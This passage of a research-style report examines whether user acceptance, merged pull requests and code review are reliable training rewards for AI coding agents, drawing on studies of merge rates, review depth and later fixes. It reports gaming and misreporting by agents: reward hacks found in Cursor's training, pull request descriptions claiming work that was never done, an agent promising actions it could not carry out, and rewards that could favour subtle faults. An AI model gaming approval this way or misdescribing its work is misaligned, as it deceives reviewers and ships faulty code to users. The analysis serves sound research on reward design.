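Cursor's report is good evidence that these problems occurred, because the company has little reason to invent failures in its training and its explanations are specific enough to be plausible. The report cannot show how common such problems are, since a company can report only the hacks it has found and will more readily report those it has fixed. Cursor also has a commercial interest in presenting the hacks as useful bug reports.

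Checking the edits that users keep would provide more informative evidence. Cursor could take samples from before and after training on user responses, match them for difficulty, and use experts or extensive tests to look for defects. If a larger share of the kept edits were wrong after training, while Composer's edits as a whole were no worse, users would have become more willing to accept incorrect code. The persistence rate cannot show this, and Jackson and colleagues report no such check.

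Information about other coding products is less direct. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a filter that Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot in 2022, when Copilot mainly completed code. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. They guess that GitHub had trained the filter to predict acceptance. Even if they are right, such a filter only affects which suggestions people see, not how the underlying model writes code.

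It is also unclear how much Cursor still relies on live responses. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and by November the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer. SpaceXAI makes the Grok models and had already worked with Cursor on Grok 4.5, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding and office tasks but does not mention rewards from live users.

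## Agent pull requests in public repositories

Cursor's records of which edits its users kept are private, but coding agents also submit pull requests to public projects, where anyone can read the code, the discussion and the outcome. Most research on these pull requests uses Li and colleagues' AIDev dataset, which covers five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Nothing public indicates that any company trained its agent on these merges. The data can show which features of a pull request correlate with approval, and so what a reward for merging might reinforce, but not what any agent learned.

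### What a merge records

Researchers mostly use AIDev's subset of 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) found that the projects had merged 71% of them. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the pull requests took to be merged or closed.

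| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Median time to merge or closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | about 1 minute |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 2 hours |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 9 hours |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 13 hours |

Nobody reviews an unfamiliar change in a minute, so when a Codex pull request is merged that quickly, the developer who asked for the change had probably looked at it before opening the pull request, or else merged it unread. Farrag (2026) notes in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many agent pull requests appear under the account of a developer who often works on the project. Such a merge is more like a Cursor user keeping an edit than a colleague approving a change.

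Codex also wrote 65% of the pull requests and 75% of the merged ones. Anything typical of Codex will therefore correlate with merging, whether or not reviewers care about it.

Rejection is weak evidence of faulty code. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged pull requests, of which they could still open 562. No person had meaningfully engaged with 228 of these, another 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed automated checks. Reviewers objected that the code was incorrect or incomplete in only 34, or 6%. Wrong code should be a more common reason for rejecting bug fixes. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) studied fixes by the four agents other than Codex, 46% of which projects had rejected. In a sample of 306 rejections, the researchers found a problem with the implementation in 31 and no clear reason for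 151.

A developer who scored every unmerged pull request as 0 would therefore often penalise an agent because its pull request was ignored or arrived late. This would mostly add noise to the reward.

### Smaller changes and approval

Reviewers seem to miss a larger share of the defects in long changes, but longer changes do not appear more likely to be approved. Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged agent changes tended to be larger than merged ones. The difference was small. In a random pair of one unmerged and one merged pull request, the unmerged one has more changed lines about 58% of the time. They also state that each additional line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%, but their regression coefficient implies a drop of only about 0.3% per thousand additional lines. A few enormous changes may dominate that regression, so the effect among ordinary changes could be larger.

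Reviewers do object to large pull requests. One maintainer in the sample wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". But automated checks probably screen out some of them. Abujadallah and colleagues studied rejected fixes and found a median of 293 changed lines in those with technical problems, nearly all of which were failed checks, compared with 103 in those with a faulty implementation. Large changes may also be attempts at harder tasks.

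Farrag cites work by Destefanis and others in which larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent, so the mix of agents is not the whole explanation. But Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found no detectable link between the number of added lines and acceptance after adjusting for the project's usual merge rate, the requester's record and other differences.

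Rewarding an agent for merged pull requests would therefore probably not teach it to write long changes to hide defects. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which reviewers were more likely to object to something in a 1,000-line change than in a 100-line one. A preference for small changes can still do harm when the complete solution is longer than a partial one, as with the delivery repair.

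### Descriptions that do not match the code

An agent that writes its own pull request description could win approval by claiming to have done more than it did. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches between description and code in 23,247 agent pull requests. Their score is based on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions were changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. Projects merged 28.3% of these and 80.0% of the others.

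This seems to show that reviewers punish misleading descriptions, but the score detects only crude mismatches, such as a description that mentions tests when no test file has changed. Among 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand, about 74% of those the score flagged were real mismatches, and it found only 55% of all mismatches. The researchers counted partial mismatches as matches. An accurate description that leads a reviewer to stop looking too early, as the delivery repair's might, would score well.

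Copilot also accounts for much of the difference in merge rates. It wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects merged only eight of its 234. In 74% of the Copilot mismatches that the researchers classified by hand, the description included changes that were not in the code. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Many of these pull requests were therefore probably unfinished, and their descriptions were still plans. A reviewer needs little vigilance to reject an empty change. Without Copilot, projects merged about 62% of the flagged pull requests and 82% of the unflagged ones, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. Among the other four agents, the gap is statistically significant only for Codex.

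Projects merged 115 of the flagged pull requests. Their reviewers were not necessarily deceived, since the code may have been fine and the description merely careless. Descriptions that leave out significant changes are more likely to mislead a reviewer. They made up 22% of the 432 partial and complete mismatches that Gong and colleagues classified, but the researchers do not compare merge rates by type of mismatch. Their results suggest that rewarding agents for merged pull requests would discourage them from describing work they never did, but provide little evidence about subtler omissions.

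### Well-organised descriptions and commit messages

A readable description can also help an agent. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues report that pull requests with more structured descriptions received faster responses and reached a decision sooner. But they compared the average styles of five agents, so this result rests on very few cases. Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists, and its pull requests finished fastest. It also made smaller changes, and many of its users may have decided to merge before the pull request was opened. Cursor mostly wrote plain text but still had the second-highest merge rate. The researchers acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain the association.

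Each saved step of a code change comes with a short note called a commit message. Rabbi and colleagues used a classifier to identify the messages that explained both what had changed and why. Of these, 45.6% belonged to merged pull requests, compared with 58.0% of the less informative messages. This doesn't necessarily mean that good messages put reviewers off, because most of Codex's messages were uninformative and projects merged most of its pull requests anyway. For Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code combined, the figures were 48% for informative messages and 50% for the rest. Devin's informative messages were in merged pull requests much less often than its uninformative ones, but the study doesn't establish why. The results give no sign that rewarding agents for merged pull requests would teach them to explain their commits.

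### Redundant code and security warnings

The delivery bug remained because the invoice program had its own copy of the rule. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents create more such copies than people do. They took 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, and compared each new function with the project's existing functions, using a model that can recognise similar behaviour in differently written code. They scored each pull request by the similarity of its closest match. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

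Reviewers did not seem to mind repetition in agents' code. In a wider set of 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, comments on agents' work contained less anger and disgust, and more neutral or joyful language, than comments on people's work. Huang and colleagues conclude that because agents' code looks plausible and works, reviewers don't check whether it repeats other code.

The conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The researchers did not test whether the reviewers of redundant code had noticed the redundancy, and people may get less angry at a program than at a colleague. The score also uses only the closest match, so a pull request that adds many functions will tend to score higher than one that adds few, even if each function is equally original.

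Reviewers sometimes point out code that an agent has overlooked. In one of Farrag's examples, a reviewer recommended a function from a file that the agent's pull request had not touched. Farrag searched 92,042 comments on agent pull requests from December 2024 to September 2026 and found that 6.5% named something in the project outside the change. The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. These references were more common in larger projects, and the study found no robust difference in this trend between agent and human pull requests. Farrag's count does not measure how often reviewers should have looked beyond the diff but didn't.

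Security warnings allow a more direct comparison with approval. Rabbi and colleagues identified 675 security-related agent pull requests and ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, on each project before and after the change. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for each agent.

| Outcome | Pull requests | With at least one new warning |
|---|---|---|
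| Merged | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Closed without a merge | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Projects merged 64% of the pull requests with a new Semgrep warning and 61% of those without one, counting only pull requests they had decided on. A reward for merging would have given the agents almost no incentive to avoid the patterns that Semgrep detects.

Not every warning indicates a real vulnerability, and reviewers may have correctly judged some of them harmless. The table also leaves out how many warnings each change had, and the change with the most, 109, was rejected. Even so, if many warnings were serious and reviewers had noticed them, the merged changes should have had fewer than the rejected ones.

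Rabbi and colleagues also found that pull requests containing test code had about half the odds of acceptance of those without, after adjusting for other differences. Changes that need tests may be riskier, or the agents' tests may have been poor. If reviewers were put off by the additional code, rewarding agents for merged pull requests would discourage them from writing tests.

*AI builds, We Analyze* (Ghammam and Almukhtar, 2026) studied build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program. Agents had changed 945 of these files in 387 pull requests. An automated checker found 364 new quality issues in 66 of the files, most often a loosely specified version number that could let a component's version change unnoticed. The agents also removed issues from 31 files. Projects merged 61% of the pull requests, often after a review that said only "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), but the paper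 does not report whether changes with new issues were merged less often.

### How much review the changes received

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's subset. Another 22.7% had comments only from AI reviewers, and 15.9% had at least one comment from a person. By this count, 84% had no human review, though other papers have cited that share as 61.4%.

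The count probably understates human involvement. Duma and colleagues analysed 39,122 comments, exactly the number in AIDev's table of discussion comments. Li and colleagues list review verdicts and comments on specific lines of code in separate tables. If Duma and colleagues used only the discussion table, they missed reviewers who only clicked to approve or commented only on lines of code. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues combined all three tables and found written feedback from non-bot accounts on 22% of the same pull requests. They excluded entries without text, which presumably included some silent approvals.

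Human participation is low on people's pull requests too. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found human comments on 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. The comments on agents' work were more often instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, which a person can give without reading the code. These instructions made up 26% of human comments on agents' work, compared with 2% on people's work.

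*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a larger difference between agents and people. Among projects that sometimes merge without review, the share of agent pull requests that received no review was 69% for tests, 41% for restructured code and 25% for bug fixes. For people's pull requests, it was 8% to 14%, depending on the type of task. The paper suggests that projects choose which agent changes to review by how risky they seem. That is sensible for a single change, but an unread test can let faults through for years. Skipping review could also affect training, because if nobody reads an agent's tests, a reward for merging gives the agent no reason to make them thorough.

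*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), by Zhong and colleagues, found that conversations had 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about a fifth of a round. The researchers analysed 278,790 conversations, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

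More rounds may mean that reviewers examine agents' code more carefully, or that agents are slower to do what reviewers ask. The results lean towards the second explanation. A reviewer's comment led to a related code change without further exchanges in 47.6% of conversations about human-written code, but in 17.5% of those about AI-written code. Zhong and colleagues also describe an agent that promised actions it could not carry out.

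*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a better-matched comparison. It pairs 567 pull requests written using Claude Code with 567 that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without it.

| | With Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged without revision, as a share of merges | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
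| Median length of description | 355 words | 56 words |

Only the differences in merge rate and description length are clearly larger than chance would explain. Of the revisions to Claude Code pull requests, 48% included a bug fix. Somebody therefore found faults in many of the revised changes before the merge, although it could have been the submitting developer rather than a reviewer. An unrevised change may have been correct, or its faults may have gone unnoticed.

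### Popularity, task type and the age of the agents

Projects merged 84% of the Claude Code pull requests in this matched sample but 59% of those in AIDev's subset. The matched study included projects with as few as 10 stars, excluded pull requests that were still open, and required developers to have other contributions to the same project. Farrag cites work by Bhavnagri in which more popular projects merged agent pull requests less often. Popular projects may have stricter reviewers, or they may attract more unwanted contributions. A feature common in small, permissive projects can therefore correlate with approval even if it doesn't influence any reviewer.

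Task type causes a similar problem. According to Ehsani and colleagues, projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. Documentation changes rarely break a program, so approval in a mixed sample partly reflects the safety of the task. Merge rates still differ between agents within a single task type. Projects merged 82% of Codex's bug fixes and 43% of Devin's. Codex may write better fixes, or its users may more often submit changes they have already accepted.

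Most of these pull requests date from between December 2024 and July 2025, and the agents now run on newer models. Current agents probably submit fewer changes that are empty or fail their tests. Reviewers would then have fewer easy reasons to reject a change, and the remaining defects would tend to be harder to see. Reviewing habits are changing too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the share of agent pull requests without review fell steadily over the study period. Merge rates from 2025 are therefore a weak guide to what training on approval would reward now.

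### Fixes after the merge

Later bug fixes can reveal faults in approved code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests in AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. They looked for bug fixes that changed one of the same files within 30 days, then used a language model to judge whether each fix repaired the earlier change. When they checked a sample by hand, 90% of the fixes that the model had accepted did repair the earlier change.

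Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged changes and 2.3% of people's needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). So agents' merged code probably needed early repairs more often, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

This does not show that reviewers missed a larger share of the defects in agents' code. The agents may have submitted more defects, in which case the same detection rate would let more through. Fast merging could also contribute. If a developer merges an agent's change within minutes and finds a fault an hour later, the repair counts as a fix after the merge. If the pull request had stayed open for a day, the same repair would have been an ordinary revision. The gap between agents and people already existed on the first day.

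At the time of the merge, little distinguished the agent changes that would need a fix, and a developer could not use the amount of review to decide which merges to trust. Overall, the changes that needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and received slightly fewer comments. Within a given project, however, changes with more comments or more commits had higher odds of needing a fix. Difficult changes probably attract more discussion and also break more often, as in the review records of human-written code.

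Studies that follow code for longer disagree about why programmers later change agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite work by Rahman and Shihab in which programmers modified agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports instead that later changes to AI-generated files mostly added features, while changes to human-written files mostly fixed bugs. Some researchers count any later change to a file, others a change to the same line, and others only verified fixes. These measures are not interchangeable, and code may go unchanged either because it is correct or because nobody uses it.

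A verified fix would be a useful delayed training signal. Among agents' merged changes with a full month of data, about 4.5% received one within 30 days. If one in five merged changes contained a defect, fixes would expose about 22% of the defective changes in the first month. In the earlier example where reviewers slightly preferred defective patches, exposing one in sixteen of them was enough to remove their advantage.

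However, the developer would have to withdraw the original reward, not just reward the repair. Of the verified fixes to agents' changes, 70% came from the same agent that had made the change. If each merge earned a reward, an agent that submitted a faulty change and then repaired it would earn one more reward than an agent that got it right the first time.

Even a carefully adjusted reward would be limited by the search for fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could link a fix to an earlier change only if both edited the same file. A later fix to the invoice program would therefore not count against the original delivery repair.

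## Surveys and workplace data on reviewing AI-written code

Public pull requests show little about how much else their reviewers had to read. Company records show more, and they suggest that AI tools have considerably increased reviewers' workload. In surveys, many reviewers also say they are stricter with AI-written code, though the records only partly support this. If they are stricter, fewer faulty changes should be approved, which would make approval a better reward for training coding agents.

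### Longer waits for approval

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so they could compare changes at firms after adoption with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted the tools. In the August version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks that firms completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to review, which took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often.

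The November version covers 655 firms and includes data through August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports its main results in a blog post, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, while completed tasks rose by 13.7%, a result of borderline statistical significance. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, and comments per change by 38.6%. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

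Earlier that week, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to a flood of code by approving it as a formality. After reading the paper, he withdrew the claim and concluded that the typical firm responds "by reading harder". His figures don't quite establish this. The stage counted as active review took 58.5% longer, but much of that may be time spent waiting for a reply. If it were all working time, 35.7% more pull requests at 58.5% more time each would take 115% more review labour. Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by 43.4%, almost exactly as much as the number of lines. By this rough calculation, reviewers spend about as much effort on each line as before.

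The additional comments could mean that reviewers are more careful or that there is more in the code to object to. The steady number of bug reports could mean that reviewers caught the additional defects or that nobody has run into them yet. Woodruff also points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

Firms cannot easily clear the review queue by hiring more reviewers. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and at Microsoft, reviewers who were new to a piece of code made far fewer useful comments on it.

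### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at one medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. By April 2026 the company had reached the target and labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

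| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median length of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI probably caused only part of the increase in output. The main estimate in He et al. is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and that the rest of the increase came from changes that affected everybody at the company.

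Although a smaller share of pull requests received a written comment, the number that did rose by about two thirds, because the company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The company also had 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of commented pull requests per reviewer was nearly unchanged. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers have a fixed capacity for detailed review and that most of the additional code went without it.

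The median change was also 74% longer than before, so reading twice as many changes at the old speed would take about three and a half times as long. Reviewers seem unlikely to have found that time, and the records on reading speed suggest that they would miss more defects if they read faster. Still, a reviewer may approve a change without comment because she has read it closely and found nothing wrong.

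Changes are growing less than this at some firms. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the number of lines rose only slightly faster than the number of pull requests, which implies the average change became about 6% longer. Jellyfish itself has reported that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code on average.

Comments became more frequent at Chen and Stratton's firms and rarer at He and colleagues' company. The two studies may both be right, because the average number of comments can rise while more changes receive none, if people discuss the other changes at greater length. He and colleagues' company had also begun to approve some changes automatically, which other firms may not do.

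If the company trained an agent on its merges, the reward would reflect little human judgement, because nearly a third of the pull requests had no human review and about half had only an approval without comment. Many of the objections an agent could learn from would come from automated tests and the AI reviewer.

### What a stable revert share leaves out

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is reassuring, because programmers would have had to undo more changes if reviewers had begun to let through many that crashed the program or broke a page. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the project's store of code) than a new feature.

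But programmers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, of which 10 have an obvious fault and are reverted, and 50 have a fault that nobody notices. A year later it merges 2,000 changes a month, of which 20 are reverted for an obvious fault and 200 have an unnoticed one. The revert rate is 1% in both months, but the share of changes with an unnoticed fault has doubled from 5% to 10%.

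Programmers may also repair a known fault with a bug fix instead of a revert. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, so bug fixes became a larger share of pull requests. The researchers had no records of the reported bugs and could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Their two-week check would also miss repairs made by a colleague or in a different repository.

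He and colleagues describe their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out a slow one. In the invented example, a training reward that accounted for reverts would still count 200 faulty changes a month as successes.

### Reviewers' stated standards

For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Because each person answered both sets, differences between the answers cannot be due to who responded.

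| Respondents who said that they would | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Block approval if doubts remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Pause the review because it was unclear who was responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Of the respondents, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes, and 64.9% said they trusted them less at the start. They were less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence and gave more priority to reading the tests, running the code and checking the surrounding context. These are sensible responses to known blind spots, since a reviewer who checked the context of the delivery repair would have some chance of finding the invoice program.

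Blocking the changes that reviewers doubt makes approval a better reward only if reviewers doubt wrong changes more often than correct ones. Suppose reviewers doubt 20% of correct changes, 50% of changes with an obvious fault and 10% of changes with a subtle fault, and approve all the others. They might doubt so few of the subtly faulty changes because those are simple, partial fixes.

| Approval rate | Block one doubtful change in five | Block two in five |
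|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | 92% |
| Conspicuous fault | 90% | 80% |
| Inconspicuous fault | 98% | 96% |

The stricter reviewers approve fewer faulty changes, whether the faults are conspicuous or inconspicuous. But they approve inconspicuously faulty code more often than correct code by four percentage points, compared with two for the less strict reviewers. A training reward depends on such differences, so stricter review could teach an agent to avoid conspicuous faults while strengthening its preference for inconspicuous ones. The result would be better if reviewers doubted correct changes the least, but nobody has measured whether they do.

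*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by the same researchers, covers what happens before a review begins. It also describes 239 respondents from 31 countries, so it probably uses the same survey and should not count as independent confirmation. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes on principle and were willing to spend time on a change if it was limited in scope, had a reason that fit the project and had passed more than the automatic checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. When these things are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, a burden the paper calls "reviewability debt".

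An agent can learn to meet some of these conditions, such as keeping its changes small and explaining their purpose, without writing more correct code. It would be harder for it to supply a person who understands the change, and some projects now require one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, in which 118 had a policy on AI contributions and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

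### Pressure and AI assistance

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked about working conditions as well as standards. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom did an unusual amount of reviewing, and then emailed a survey to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code there. About 9% replied, giving 2,590 usable responses. Respondents who had worked before AI-assisted coding compared their experience then and now.

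| Experience since AI-assisted coding began | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 20% | 47% |

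The last row shows a rare improvement. AI tools write detailed descriptions, so reviewers less often find that a description lacks context. Yet 42% of respondents said they now spend extra time on poorly explained changes more often, while 25% said less often. A good description may be less useful if the person submitting the change does not understand the code well enough to answer questions about it.

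One interviewee described an AI-written patch that fixed the reported problem but would have broken mail viewing about 99% of the time. The team realised this only after merging it. Another interviewee said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

Survey respondents were less critical of code authors than the interviewees were. They said authors were less likely than before to ignore comments or repeat mistakes. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads see more of these problems, so the problems may be less common than the interviewees described.

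Most respondents (82%) had used AI to help them review code, but neither using it nor seeing its comments was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty, most likely because those with the most to review are the most inclined to try it. The result therefore does not show that AI review is useless, but it does suggest that adopting it is not enough to clear a review backlog.

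Most respondents (78%) thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. But 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried that often that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. An incomplete AI review can still improve on what a hurried person would have done alone. However, in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's review did not help developers find more of the seeded issues, so people's impression that their reviews have improved is weak evidence that they find more defects.

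*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a smaller survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, ran the survey with sponsorship from the AI review company CodeRabbit. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software according to 45% of respondents, and 47% said their organisations let agents review code that the same agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit has an interest in all three results, because it sells extra review capacity and a reviewer separate from the agent that wrote the code.

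### Stated caution and observed behaviour

Records from the company He and colleagues studied show some sign that reviewers examined AI-written changes more closely, as would be expected from the standards reviewers reported to Rahman and colleagues. Among changes by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, those with the AI label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but were just as likely to be merged. Reviewers therefore seem to have been slightly more careful with AI-written code while becoming less thorough with code in general.

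Other records, by contrast, suggest that AI-written code gets less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of those without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Among reviewed changes, human comments per thousand lines fell to about half their early-2024 level. Like found-defect density, this figure depends partly on the code being reviewed.

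In public projects, the share of agents' merged changes without human review has fallen towards the level for people's changes, but the developer who started the agent is often the only person who looks. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports this for 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of people's. Agents' work receives more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. The paper also cites work by Yu and others in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' changes and commented less over time.

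The survey answers could be honest and still predict behaviour poorly. Respondents said what they would do if doubts remained, but a reviewer has to read closely enough to have doubts. Someone who always blocks changes she doubts can still approve dozens that she has only skimmed. Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking results suggest a similar gap between how carefully people say they read AI-labelled code and how carefully they do read it. The surveys and the records also mostly cover different people, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to respond to the surveys.

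The main limitation of surveys is that reviewers cannot report the defects they overlooked. Surveys can show what reviewers worry about and where they feel short of time, but they cannot measure detection or false approval rates. Giving the same people a questionnaire and then a set of changes with seeded defects would show whether those who claim to be stricter catch more of the defects.

### Whether people should keep reviewing

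Some companies no longer expect people to read code. Newman and colleagues quote instructions from StrongDM, a software company, that forbid human review of its agents' code. But they also cite guidelines from Debian, a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, that require human review of every pull request.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. In his view, agents can now serve all of its purposes at lower cost, including finding defects, enforcing conventions and spreading knowledge. He considers having agents write code and people check it a dead end, because people would become the bottleneck and would approve plausible code without real scrutiny when checking it properly takes too much effort. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and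 code for which a named person is legally responsible.

The records support part of this argument. Reviewers have become a bottleneck at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, and most of the additional reviews at the company He and colleagues studied were approvals without comment. An agent can also search a whole project without tiring, so it might well find the forgotten invoice rule that a person reading only the diff would miss.

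His evidence that human review provides no real assurance is weaker. He cites Czerwonka and colleagues for the claim that people approve agents' code as a formality, but their paper is from 2015 and has no data on agents. His evidence that agents are capable enough comes largely from SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, of which the best agents solve more than 80%. A task counts as solved when the agent's code passes the project's tests, but the faulty delivery repair also passed its tests.

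Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing agent may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code. He proposes having several agents, preferably based on different models, review each change and requiring them to agree. This should help, but probably less than one would expect from the number of reviewers, since Zhou's panel of three AI judges accepted more than half of a trained model's wrong answers in mathematics. Stronger models would do better on such problems, but they would also have to judge harder work.

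The main alternative is to let AI check the details and have people concentrate on design and intent. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents who could compare said their reviews had already shifted towards design and intent, while 14% disagreed. 56% said they now spend more effort checking whether a change addresses the right problem. A person may know things that appear nowhere in the code, such as whether the shop meant its delivery offer to apply to business customers, which an agent would have to ask about even after reading every file.

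Part of this shift is involuntary, because reviewers with too much to read have to skip something. It may also be hard to sustain. Interviewees said that reviewing code was how they kept up with what their product did, and for that reason one was reluctant to let his review agent work alone. Among respondents, 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for understanding the code, and 38% disagreed. If people lose that understanding, they will also become worse at judging design.

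Under this division of labour, a reviewer who looks only at design and intent will approve a well-designed change with a wrong comparison in it, so an agent cannot learn from her approval to get comparisons right. The agent's developer would need a separate reward for the details, and that reward would miss any errors that the tests or AI reviewers used to produce it missed.
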